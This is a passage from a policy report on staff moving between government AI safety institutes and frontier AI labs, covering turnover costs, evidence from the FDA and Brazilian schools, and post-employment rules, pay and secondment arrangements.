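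The companies, the non-profits and the retired officials all gained, but the public may have lost. Companies that hired officials earned less than half the return on investment of those that did not, so the extra loans may have gone to weaker businesses. Such businesses might have sought public money even without a well-connected recruit, but Incerti found no significant difference in loans before the hire, which is evidence against this. However, when he matched companies over the two years before the hire instead of one, the overall increase was no longer statistically significant. The increase in the year of the hire remained significant for officials from the two economic ministries, so the best-supported finding is a brief gain from those hires.

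Critics suspect AI companies of similar motives. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, published by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, Dardari (2026) describes the revolving door as a tool for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The Japanese study shows that companies can gain in this way. But Japanese officials are typically generalists, whereas a tester who can find faults in AI agents offers technical skill as well as contacts.

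### What former officials do at frontier labs

The two testers who left AISI for OpenAI mainly use their technical skills there, while Clifford's job at Anthropic draws more on contacts and political knowledge. The clearest example of a job that uses knowledge of evaluators is one Anthropic advertised with a January 2026 deadline.

Anthropic advertised for a *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships* to be its main point of contact with CAISI and AISI. The hire would manage tests of models before and after release, help the lawyers negotiate agreements with the institutes, oversee the access to models that those agreements allow, and decide which requests from outside safety organisations to prioritise. Anthropic suggested that a good candidate might have worked at or with CAISI, AISI or another evaluator such as METR. It offered $230,000 to $265,000, excluding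 shares. Even the lower figure is 18 per cent above AISI's ceiling for technical staff and about three times the top of its range for policy staff.

A former AISI tester in this post could help the institute by getting its staff the access they most needed. But the tester would also know how little access AISI had settled for before, which could help Anthropic offer less. The advertisement doesn't give the holder a say over whether to release a model, but the duties include making outside tests useful to the company's own safety teams, so the holder could influence a release indirectly.

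A job advertisement shows what a company wanted, but not whom it hired or what that person changed. There seems to be no documented case of a former official changing a lab's testing, disclosure or safety policy. Undocumented cases may well exist, because labs seldom explain who proposed a change. If a lab hired an AISI tester and then gave the institute two more weeks with each new model, an outsider would still need to know whether the recruit had argued for the extra time and whether the lab had been about to grant it anyway.

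Labs can also find out what evaluators want without hiring them. Anthropic communicated daily with CAISI and AISI during critical phases of their work together, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A recruit adds most by bringing skills that conversation can't convey, such as the ability, gained through long practice, to judge which attacks are worth pursuing. But some of the things a lab can't learn by asking are confidential, such as how a rival's safeguards work or which tests AISI plans to run next. A recruit who passed on that information would be repeating the offence committed at KPMG.

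### How much influence a former official has

Even a well-informed recruit may have little say. A safety researcher can advise executives to delay a model but usually cannot make them do it. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton said that many safety researchers want to do the right thing but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. Benton left for METR, hoping that independent checks would change the companies' incentives. This is one person's view of safety staff in general, but former officials at a lab would work under the same pressure.

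A recruit without influence could still be useful to a lab as a sign of good intentions. The lab could tell ministers that people who once tested models for the government now work on its safety team, and ministers might then see less need for binding rules. In that case, the public would have been better off if the lab had hired someone with no government background.

Defenders of these moves reply that labs need people who know what outside evaluators require. This argument is most convincing where a bad evaluation is expensive. Audit firms recruited inspectors after bad reports, and a lab that fails to satisfy the EU AI Office risks a large fine, so it has good reason to listen to someone who knows how the office judges evidence of safety. A lab can more easily ignore a former tester's advice about how to satisfy AISI, which cannot impose fines. If AISI lost so many staff that labs stopped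 taking its findings seriously, its former testers would probably lose influence inside the labs as well.

A former official's powers at a company are a better guide to their influence than their job title. Someone who can delay a release or take a concern directly to the board has much more influence than someone who can only write a memo. Investors in Japan seem to have made a similar distinction. Share prices rose by about 2.2 per cent when newspapers reported that a company had hired a top official as an executive, manager or adviser, but hardly moved when the official became a director. Several people Incerti interviewed thought directors hired this way added little.

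AISI could check whether a lab that hired one of its testers had made its models safer or only better at passing AISI's tests. Suppose the lab's last model resisted 70 of 100 attacks in tests the tester had worked on, and its next model resists 90. AISI could then try 100 new attacks of similar difficulty, devised after the tester left. If the new model resists about 90 of these, the improvement is probably real, but if it resists only 72, the lab probably prepared for the tests it knew about. AISI could also run the same attacks on models from labs that had hired nobody from AISI, to see how much of any real improvement was industry-wide.

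## What public agencies lose when skilled staff leave, and what extra staff buy

When a tester leaves AISI for a lab, the institute has to manage with an empty post, find a successor and train them, none of which benefits the lab. The successor may bring newer skills, so the net loss could be large or small. Nobody appears to have measured it at a government AI body, but there is evidence from other public services. Brazilian pupils scored slightly lower after a change of mayor brought new staff into their schools. American drug inspectors carried out fewer inspections, even though their agency hired as many people as it lost. Adding staff does seem to increase output, since the FDA reviewed new drugs about three months faster for every 100 people it added.

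### What one departure costs

| Cost | What the team loses | How far records and software help |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy | The work of the empty post | Slightly, since colleagues can still run automated tests |
| Recruitment and vetting | Managers' time for interviews and security checks | Hardly at all |
| Learning time | Part of the successor's output, and the time colleagues spend teaching | A great deal, if the tools are well documented |
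| Tacit knowledge | Judgement that nobody wrote down, such as when an odd result is a software bug | Partly, through notes on attacks that failed and why |
| Relationships | The trust of people at the labs and in the intelligence services | They preserve names and agreements but not trust |

A manager can estimate the vacancy and learning costs in weeks of lost work. Suppose the post is empty for V weeks. The successor's output then rises steadily from nothing to normal over T weeks, while a colleague spends a share a of each week teaching. The team loses

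V + T/2 + aT.

HRreview's *It costs over £30K to replace a staff member*, an older article on staff turnover, reports that technology workers in private firms took 29 weeks to become fully productive, while recruits from the same sector took 15. If a tester's post is empty for 16 weeks and teaching the new recruit takes a quarter of a colleague's time, the team loses about 38 weeks of work with a typical recruit and about 27 with one from the same sector. Having a successor ready on the day the tester leaves would save 16 weeks, more than hiring from the same sector saves.

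Public software shortens a successor's learning time, since they may have used Inspect for years before applying. Other employers can use that skill too, so public tools probably make departures more likely but less disruptive.

The formula leaves out tacit knowledge and relationships, which are harder to price. AISI may lose more than most regulators when a relationship ends, because its access to models depends on the labs' goodwill.

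### Brazilian schools did worse after a change of party

Comparing agencies with high and low turnover can mislead, because people also leave agencies that are already doing badly. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, avoided this problem by studying close elections for mayor in Brazil, where a new party often replaces municipal staff well below the top level. Towns where a new party narrowly won should closely resemble towns where the ruling party narrowly kept office, so any later difference between them is probably due to the change of party.

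In Brazil, municipal schools replaced more of their staff after a new party won the election. One year after the election, their pupils' test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower in fourth grade and 0.05 lower in eighth grade, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). A drop of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. Local schools that the municipality did not run showed no effect, so a general change in the town cannot explain the result. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main findings with only minor differences in the calculations.

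The drop is small, and turnover may not account for all of it. A new mayor can also change how municipal schools spend their money, and may choose replacement staff for their loyalty. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, a companion paper by the same three economists, found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher where a new party had taken office, and that the hiring took place within the first few months. AISI selects its technical staff through technical interviews and usually replaces them one at a time, so a typical departure should do less damage than the upheaval in these schools.

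In slides from 2018, Akhtari and colleagues noted that turnover could also improve a public service by replacing people who have held their posts for too long. In Brazil, the loss of skill and the disruption evidently outweighed any such benefit.

### FDA inspectors left as fast as the agency could hire

The FDA sends investigators to factories that make drugs for the American market. Like AI testers, they are specialists who examine a company's product and need long practice to do it well. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 investigator posts between October 2021 and June 2024, and lost 105. The vacancy rate still rose from 9 per cent in November 2021 to 16 per cent in June 2024, perhaps because the number of authorised posts had changed.

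The FDA carried out 1,065 inspections in fiscal 2023, 36 per cent fewer than in 2019. It blamed the fall partly on a shortage of investigators. Turnover does not explain the whole decline, because the pandemic had also interrupted inspections, although the FDA had largely resumed them by March 2022.

The vacancy rate understates the lost capacity, because new staff cannot do the whole job at first. The FDA aims for recruits to inspect American factories alone within 18 months, and they typically need two to three years before they can inspect foreign ones alone. By May 2024, about 63 per cent of investigators had joined within the previous five years. Experienced investigators also completed fewer inspections because they were training the others. FDA officials told GAO that matching the old number of inspections would be very difficult with so many inexperienced staff, even with the same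 headcount as before.

High turnover among the FDA's junior investigators later caused a shortage of senior ones. The agency fills its posts in India and China with experienced investigators from its main pool, but in June 2024 more than a third of that pool could not yet inspect a foreign factory alone. Four of the seven posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant, although these two countries have nearly 40 per cent of the foreign factories that supply the United States. Fear of lockdowns and China's security laws also put candidates off.

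The agency's officials knew that constant travel and heavy workloads drove investigators away, but they had no full plan to reduce either, because doing so would have immediately meant fewer inspections. An AI institute could make the same mistake if it responded to a shortage of testers by giving the remaining ones every new model to test.

### Moves within government and moves out of it

Of the 105 investigators who left their posts, 61 per cent took other jobs at the FDA, 29 per cent left the agency and 10 per cent retired. Investigator turnover was 22 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, but only about 9 per cent of investigators left the FDA altogether each year. At least 42 per cent of those who moved to other FDA centres did so for the same salary, so money was not always the reason for an internal move.

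Britain has a similar pattern. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, found in its 2019 report *Moving on* that several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, lost a quarter of their staff each year. Johnstone (2019), in *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*, reports that only around 9 per cent of staff left the civil service. The institute estimated that excessive turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. It thought the indirect costs were higher, because changes of leadership had contributed to problems in large projects such as Universal Credit, a reform of welfare payments.

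The think tank later corrected its claim that senior officials stay less than two years in a post. The data showed that officials currently in post had been there for less than two years on average. Their complete stays will be longer, because they have not yet left.

Turnover across the civil service has since fallen, from 12.7 per cent in 2023/24 to 8.9 per cent in 2024/25. In January 2026 the Institute for Government attributed most of the fall to fewer moves between departments, possibly because of recruitment freezes, and warned ministers not to conclude that they had solved the problem. Departments do not publish figures for moves within a department. If a tester left AISI, which is now part of the Cabinet Office, for another team there, the official turnover rate would not change.

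Whether a move within government counts as a loss depends on who is paying. If a foundation funds a post to get AI models tested, the testing stops whether the tester goes to OpenAI or to the Treasury. A finance minister might welcome the move to the Treasury, because the government keeps someone who has a security clearance and understands AI, and AISI can still ask them questions.

### Extra reviewers made drug approval faster

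The clearest estimate of whether extra staff increase what an agency gets done comes from the FDA's drug reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff, or about one day shorter for each person added.

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help fund its reviewers, and critics thought these fees had bought hasty approvals. In the same study, Carpenter and his co-authors found that the amount of funding for staff affected review times much more than its source did. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, reports that they also found no evidence that large or politically active companies had benefited more from the fees. It also cites work by Olson, who found that reviews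 took longer when the agency's workload was heavier, as one would expect if staff time was the bottleneck.

If an agency has more work than its staff can do, an extra employee adds to its output whether a treasury or a charity pays the salary. When a post stands empty for six months, the agency loses half a year of that output. But the estimate doesn't separate the effect of extra staff from the effect of deadlines. In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to review applications within set times, which could have sped up its work even without more reviewers.

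The estimate also would not hold for very large changes. The FDA's drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees in fiscal 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). At 3.3 months per 100 people, that loss should have made reviews three years longer, but the typical review in 2025 still took about as long as the FDA's goals allow (Silverman, 2026, *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year*). Many of those who left were probably not reviewers, though the FDA also lost a fifth of its review staff that year (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*).

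Two-thirds of the drug centre's staff losses came in the last quarter of the fiscal year, so their full effect would appear only later. There are some signs of strain. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that the agency met all ten of its review goals for fiscal 2024 applications but could meet at most eight for fiscal 2025 applications. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, although approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26. Steven Grossman, a consultant, told BioSpace that approvals are "lagging indicators", and that staff may have hurried to finish pending work in early 2025, which would make the 2026 count look worse by comparison.

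The quality of reviews matters as well as their speed. Carpenter later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to need the FDA's strongest safety warning afterwards, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). He and his colleagues checked that these drugs had not been unusually risky to begin with. An understaffed agency can therefore meet its deadlines and still do worse work.

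Slow reviews also do harm. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) modelled an increase in FDA review times and estimated that it would make drugs more expensive to develop, eventually deterring about one new drug a year, or 2 per cent.

Unlike the FDA, which must finish its review before a drug can go on sale, AISI has no power to delay a model. If it has too few testers when a lab is about to release one, the model will probably come out on time after fewer or shallower tests. Counting the models AISI has tested would not reveal this reduction in testing.

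### Sudden losses and people whom nobody can replace

A team can absorb steady turnover much more easily than many departures at once. Suppose each newcomer to a team of ten needs a quarter of a colleague's time. If two people leave in a year and are replaced, the remaining eight each spend about 6 per cent of their time teaching. If eight leave and are replaced at once, the remaining two spend all their time teaching and can do no other work until the newcomers have learned enough to need less help.

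Parts of the American government lost many of their staff in 2025. The division that manages federal buildings shrank from more than 5,600 employees to about 3,100 that year, and Government Executive (2026) reported that its parent agency was rushing to deal with the gaps in service. The agency had meanwhile withdrawn nearly 400 of its layoff notices. GAO found that 57 per cent of those who left the federal personnel office between December 2024 and March 2026 had served for at least 11 years. The office also lost 41 per cent of its staff under 30, so it was short of both experienced people and their potential successors.

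Rebuilding an agency's staff is slow. The FDA told an industry convention in June 2026 that it wanted to hire about 2,200 people and had secured 600. In November it still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

AISI has also lost a small number of people from its alignment team to Resolution. Close colleagues often face the same problems at work and get offers from the same employers, so departures from a specialist team tend to come in groups. An average turnover rate for the whole institute would not show this, because a rate of 15 per cent could mean that every team had lost one or two people or that one team had lost almost all its staff.

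The Cabinet Office expects 1,200 people to leave by 2026/27, compared with 454 in 2024/25, mostly through a scheme that pays staff who volunteer to leave. It made these plans before it took over AISI, and they may not apply to the institute. Offering such payments to a technical team would be risky, because people with another job waiting have the most reason to accept.

Some staff also matter far more than their share of the headcount. Suppose a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs a biologist, an engineer and someone with access to secret intelligence, and nobody else can fill in for them. If each post is vacant 16 per cent of the time, the rate among FDA investigators, and vacancies occur independently, all three posts are filled only 59 per cent of the time. Training a second person for each role would help more than adding three engineers.

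Leaders can also be hard to replace because each new one changes the plan. The Institute of Public Administration (2019), an Irish body, cites a British scheme for paying farmers that had four people in charge in three years. Each brought different priorities, and the scheme struggled. AISI has had three directors since November 2023, without visible harm to its work. The chief technology officer and other senior technical staff probably provided continuity, so losing one of them at the same time as a director would be more serious.

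### Knowledge of AI models ages quickly

Some of the knowledge an agency loses when an AI tester leaves would soon have lost its value anyway. A tester's knowledge of a particular model may be nearly worthless within a year, because the lab fixes the faults that testers report and then releases a new model, on which the old attacks may not work. By contrast, an FDA investigator who learned to inspect a factory ten years ago can probably still use most of what they learned.

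An agency loses more when the knowledge that leaves would have stayed useful for longer. If a piece of knowledge is worth v a month today and loses value at a constant proportional rate δ, its total future value is v/δ. Suppose a trick for getting past one model's safeguards and an understanding of how terrorists try to obtain pathogens are each worth £1,000 a month to AISI, but the trick loses half its value every six months and the understanding every five years. Losing the trick would cost about £8,700, and losing the understanding about £87,000. The real losses would be smaller because a successor would relearn some of it, but AISI should put more effort into passing on the understanding than the trick.

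| What the tester has | How quickly it ages | How AISI can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a particular model | Within months | New testers find new attacks |
| Knowledge of how labs train models | Within a year or two | Recruit from a lab |
| Skill in designing experiments | Slowly | Recruit from a university or a lab |
| Understanding of real threats | Slowly | Clear a new person and give them time with the intelligence |
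| Trust of lab staff and intelligence officers | Slowly, while the tester stays | Work together for a long time |

The speeds in this table are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how fast AI testers' knowledge goes out of date. If they are roughly right, some turnover is useful because it opens posts for people who have recently left a lab and know its current methods. A tester who left a lab three years ago remembers methods that the lab may have abandoned.

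This benefit depends on whom the institute can hire. AISI may lose little, and could even gain, by replacing an experienced tester with another from a lab. If it can attract only new graduates, it loses judgement and gains little inside knowledge. Higher pay at the labs makes this loss more likely, because it draws testers away and makes their best replacements expensive.

Clearances and trust are the hardest things to replace quickly. Even a brilliant recruit cannot read secret intelligence until vetting is complete. Lab staff who have learned that one tester handles confidential results carefully don't yet know this about a successor. They might accept an introduction, but the successor would have to earn their trust while testing several models. AISI can start building that trust before anyone resigns by having at least two people work with each lab, so that one departure does not end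 the relationship.

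## What exit rules, service obligations and higher pay change

Governments can delay their testers' moves to frontier labs, limit what they do there, or give them reasons to stay. Officials care about such limits, since some American regulators gave up about $6,400 a year in salary to avoid a one-year restriction on contacting their old agency. There is less evidence that the restrictions improve regulation, and some restrictions have discouraged people from seeking public office.

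### Who could join a lab the next day

A mid-level tester at CAISI could leave on a Friday and start at OpenAI the following Monday. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains that American law mostly limits how former officials may represent a new employer to the government, not which jobs they take. The exceptions are narrow rules for procurement officials and bank examiners.

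The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* (section 207) permanently bars former officials from contacting the government on a new employer's behalf to influence a specific matter they worked on personally. For two years after they leave, the ban also covers matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year of service. A CAISI evaluation of a particular model would probably count as a specific matter. Breaking these rules is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if the offence is wilful.

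Senior officials also may not contact their old agency on anyone else's behalf, about any matter, for one year, according to *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023). This ban starts at a base salary of 86.5 per cent of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. The federal Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) sets level II at $228,000, so the threshold is about $197,000. The ordinary federal pay scale stops more than $20,000 below that, so the ban would not cover a tester on that scale.

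Even a senior official can join a lab immediately and advise it behind the scenes. An exception for scientific and technological information also lifts the lifetime, two-year and one-year bans on contact with the government, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *18 U.S.C. § 207 Exceptions and Waivers* (2021). A former CAISI tester at Anthropic could therefore explain to CAISI how a safeguard works, under procedures the agency accepts, but could not press the agency to soften a report the tester had helped write.

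The law restricts government affairs staff more than researchers. *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025), a guide by the law firm Covington, warns employers that a recruit from government may be unable to do the most important parts of the new job. That could happen to a former CAISI tester whom Anthropic hired to manage its dealings with CAISI.

Another law, section 208, bars current officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, including matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. For example, a tester who starts job talks with Google must stop testing Google's models.

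British testers need permission more often. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised on senior officials' new jobs, closed on 13 October 2025, and the Civil Service Commission took over its work on civil servants. The change made little difference to mid-level staff because departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, as the commission's head explained in *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025).

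The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover every grade, including people on fixed-term contracts. Staff below the senior civil service must apply for approval if, for example, they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service or saw its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Most people who test frontier models for AISI would meet at least one of these conditions. Applicants should not accept the job until the department approves it, and the department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The rules normally apply to staff at these grades for one year after they leave.

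Departments publish summaries of their decisions on senior civil servants, but they do not have to do so for junior staff, so outsiders cannot tell what conditions, if any, applied to the two testers who left AISI for OpenAI. The government has asked the Civil Service Commission to audit departments' decisions regularly, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. Pat McFadden, the minister who ordered the changes, had complained that the old system was slow and put people off government jobs.

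The EU's rule is the strictest on paper. Under Article 16 of its Staff Regulations, former staff must notify their institution of any job they plan to start within two years of leaving. The institution may forbid the job or approve it with restrictions, as the European Commission's *Communication to the Commission on the publication of information concerning occupational activities* (2022) explains. If it does not reply within 30 working days, the former employee may take the job. The article also applies to temporary and contract staff, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Information regarding occupational activities of former senior officials* (2025), so the AI Office cannot exempt a specialist by offering a short contract.

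| Body | Can a mid-level tester start at a lab the next day? | What the rules can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes | Contact with government about matters the tester worked on |
| AISI | Only if the department has already approved the move without a waiting period | The start date, lobbying and some duties, normally for one year |
| EU AI Office | Only if the Commission has already cleared the job or let its deadline pass | The job itself, or some of its duties |

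A public body with strict powers over staff departures may not use them strictly. *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Aura Salla, a European Commission adviser whose work covered disinformation and cyber security, left in February 2020 and was running Facebook's lobbying office three months later. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission generally complied with the rules but could do more to make them effective.

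### American officials gave up pay to avoid a restriction

The American pay threshold gave Kalmenovitz and his co-authors an unusual way to study officials still in office. If officials don't care about the one-year ban, the number of them at each salary should change smoothly across the threshold. If they want to avoid the ban, more of them than expected should earn just below the threshold, and fewer just above it.

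The economists looked for this pattern in nearly 20 million yearly payroll records from 166 agencies between 2004 and 2021, and found it at 33 of them, including the SEC. At those 33 agencies, about half of the staff whose pay should have been slightly above the threshold stayed below it. The staff most willing to forgo pay gave up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary. The economists assume that the same share of all staff at these agencies, about half, care about industry jobs, but they could measure it only among people paid near the threshold.

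The SEC provides the best evidence that the ban caused this. Its staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014, and their salaries clustered below the threshold only after that. Across the government, officials who approached the threshold received fewer promotions and smaller raises, although their performance bonuses did not shrink. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff also kept their pay below a threshold after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by former staff who had earned more than that.

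In the simplest version of the economists' model, an official will give up a share *s* of salary to avoid the ban, where

s = λθτ / (r − μ).

λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, and θ is the value of the private job relative to the public one. τ is the share of later private earnings that the ban would cost, r is the rate at which the official discounts future income, and μ is yearly pay growth. Suppose the chance of an offer is 5 per cent, the private job is worth twice as much, the ban would cost 4 per cent of later earnings, and r − μ is 6 per cent. The official would give up about 6.7 per cent of salary. If a lab job were worth four times as much, the figure would be 13 per cent.

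Officials whose pay had stopped just below the ban's threshold were about five percentage points more likely to leave government than comparable colleagues. About four in a thousand of the leavers in this group became lobbyists, compared with two in a thousand among leavers generally. Officials who planned to leave could avoid the ban by refusing a raise, so it missed many of the people it was meant for.

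Kalmenovitz and colleagues then tested whether the ban changed how SEC lawyers did their jobs. They compared lawyers paid up to $5,000 above the threshold with those paid up to $5,000 below it, before and after 2014. Once the ban applied, lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions than those below it, and were more likely to bring contested cases and allege fraud. This supports the quid pro quo hypothesis, since the lawyers whose job prospects had worsened became tougher.

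The result has a serious weakness. After 2014, 94 per cent of the lawyers in the comparison were below the threshold, leaving only about 60 yearly records of lawyers above it. Those who stayed above it may never have wanted a private job, so the comparison could partly reflect that preference rather than the effect of the ban. deHaan's team reached nearly the opposite conclusion about earlier SEC lawyers, from a comparison with a similar weakness.

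The economists also used their model to predict the effects of other policies. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent and the supply of staff by 0.13 per cent, because officials could still avoid it. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and the supply of staff by about 0.2 per cent. Better monitoring that doubled the cost of being lenient would halve leniency but cut the supply of staff by about 4 per cent.

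The prediction about monitoring is not decisive, because it follows almost directly from an assumption. In the model, the cost of leniency rises with its square while the benefit rises in proportion, so doubling the cost roughly halves the leniency an official chooses. The model does show a real advantage of monitoring, since an official cannot escape it by refusing a raise.

### State laws changed who took office and how long they stayed

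American states passed revolving-door laws at different times, so economists can compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) makes this comparison for electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. State utility commissioners regulate these prices, and a commissioner who hopes to work for an electricity company might let it charge more.

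The laws had no measurable effect on household or commercial prices. Industrial prices were 5 to 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a law passed, but the effect then disappeared. Other causes may explain part of this fall, because industrial prices in these states were already about 4 per cent lower in the year before the law, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Law and Long suggested that commissioners eventually had to let companies recover their rising costs, and that companies may have found other ways to influence the commissioners.

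The laws seem to have affected the commissioners' careers more. Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Commissioners barred by law from working on their previous cases had served about 3.2 fewer years than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. With only 97 people, the direction of these effects is more credible than their size. Their companion study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws also had less expertise.

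Restrictions on work after leaving can make people leave sooner, because each new case adds to the work a commissioner can't do later. The American lifetime ban could affect AI testers in the same way if they hoped to represent labs to the government, since every evaluation would add to the list of forbidden subjects. The ban would matter much less to testers who wanted to do research.

State legislators stayed in office longer under revolving door laws, which usually bar them from lobbying for a fixed period after they leave. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) found that the laws cut the share of former legislators who became lobbyists within a year by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1 per cent. Sitting legislators became more likely to run again, while the number of new candidates fell by about 15 per cent. The ban does not usually depend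 on how long a legislator has served, so staying in office does not lengthen it.

The drop in new candidates was steepest among moderates and independents. Fisman and colleagues argue that people with strong political convictions run for office whatever they can earn afterwards. If AI researchers behave similarly, a strict exit rule would deter those undecided between a lab and government, so a larger share of applicants would be people who already distrusted the labs. These applicants might be less tempted to favour a lab, but might also know less about how labs work.

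The laws do not always lower the quality of applicants. Fisman's team found mixed results for legislators' education, and they cite research by Gamalerio and Trombetta in which restrictions on Italian local officials led to better-educated politicians. They also describe a study by Brancaccio and Kang in which restricting the later jobs of American officials who issue municipal bonds led to simpler bonds. This suggests that the banks selling the bonds had lost some influence.

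### Service obligations and bonuses

A government can also require a period of service in return for training. The American CyberCorps Scholarship for Service pays for students' cybersecurity degrees, and they must then work for the government for about as long as the scholarship lasted. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan. The US Air Force requires new pilots to serve for ten years after their training, which keeps airlines from hiring them much sooner.

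Such an obligation helps an employer recover the cost of general training, but only if the debt is large enough to matter. If AISI spent £30,000 on a tester's training and a lab offered £150,000 a year more, the tester could repay the debt from the first few months' extra pay, or the lab could cover it with a signing bonus. Either way, AISI would recover its money but still lose the tester.

A scholarship would therefore suit students better than experienced researchers. Students need the money and seldom have a lab offer yet, whereas a researcher from OpenAI needs no training that AISI could offer in exchange for service. The government must also have a job waiting for each graduate, since graduates can't serve their obligation if a hiring freeze has closed the post. No government AI body appears to run such a scheme, so there is no completion rate for AI testers. Even a high rate would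 show only that people had served the time they owed, and many might leave soon afterwards.

The problem with retention bonuses is that they also go to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose seven of ten testers would stay for two more years without a bonus, and a £30,000 bonus persuades one more. AISI would pay eight bonuses, or £240,000, to keep one extra person. By the previous section's estimate, replacing a typical tester loses about 38 weeks of work, worth roughly £106,000 at AISI's top salary. The bonuses would cost less than replacing people only if they persuaded all three of the others to stay.

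A targeted bonus can be much better value. AISI could limit it to people who would be hard to replace, such as the only biologist with the necessary clearance, and pay it once they have trained a second person to do the same work.

### Higher pay could trigger the exit ban

The US government has made it easier to pay rare specialists more. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) proposed capping pay for critical posts at the top of the Executive Schedule by default, with higher pay allowed if OPM's director approves it in writing. ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that OPM issued the final rule in August and that the rule also covers agreements that commit employees to serve for a set time.

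The default maximum is now $253,100, about 30 per cent above AISI's ceiling for technical staff and slightly above the bottom of the labs' range in Europe. If its small budget allowed, CAISI could therefore compete for some people whom AISI would lose because of salary.

A tester on $253,100 would also earn well over the $197,000 threshold for the senior officials' ban. If critical pay counts as base pay for that purpose, a tester who accepted the raise could not contact CAISI on a lab's behalf for a year after leaving. A researcher might not mind, but someone hoping to manage a lab's government relations might turn the raise down, as officials at the SEC did. Congress could avoid this by basing the ban on officials' duties instead of their pay.

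### Lab employees on leave

A secondment lets someone work in government for a fixed time and then return to their old employer. The Trump administration announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. It aimed to start with around 1,000 technologists on two-year stints, some on leave from private companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that agreed to provide managers.

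Stock pay was an obstacle to joining government, because technology companies often award stock that staff receive in instalments and lose if they leave. Federal law bans outside pay for government service. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) that employees on leave from a company could in principle keep receiving stock awarded earlier. It reasoned that such stock rewards past work for the company, provided there is no deliberate, direct link between the payment and the government job.

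The opinion relies on assumptions that may not hold at CAISI. The lawyers assumed that the employer is a large public company with varied customers, and that its employee works on technology projects, does not make policy and stays out of any matter that affects the company. They did not consider start-ups. They also warned that a close relationship between the company and the agency could cause problems, and CAISI works closely with only a few labs.

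Removing a seconded tester from work on their own lab's models may not be enough to prevent a conflict of interest. A damaging report on OpenAI's new model could send customers to Anthropic, so a tester with Anthropic shares could profit from being harsh on OpenAI. Anyone who holds valuable shares in one lab may need to stay away from evaluations of its closest competitors too. An expert hired by CAISI could then test hardly any frontier models, but could still build testing software or study weaknesses that all models share.

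Ethics lawyers objected to the Tech Force arrangement. Richard Painter, who advised the White House under George W. Bush, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that administration (Nextgov/FCW, *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has promised safeguards, such as keeping these recruits out of procurement decisions (Fortune, 2026). The watchdog CREW still thought it unclear what limits would apply when the recruits returned to industry (*IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*).

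A right of return also changes an official's incentives, because a tester on leave from Google already has a reason to favour the company. But the conflict is visible from the first day, so a manager can plan around it. An ordinary tester may keep a hope of joining Google secret until talks begin, and section 208 does not cover such hopes. The patent examiners were lenient towards firms that were near their future workplaces but never hired them, which suggests that favouritism can start before any negotiation.

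### Easier entry or stricter rules

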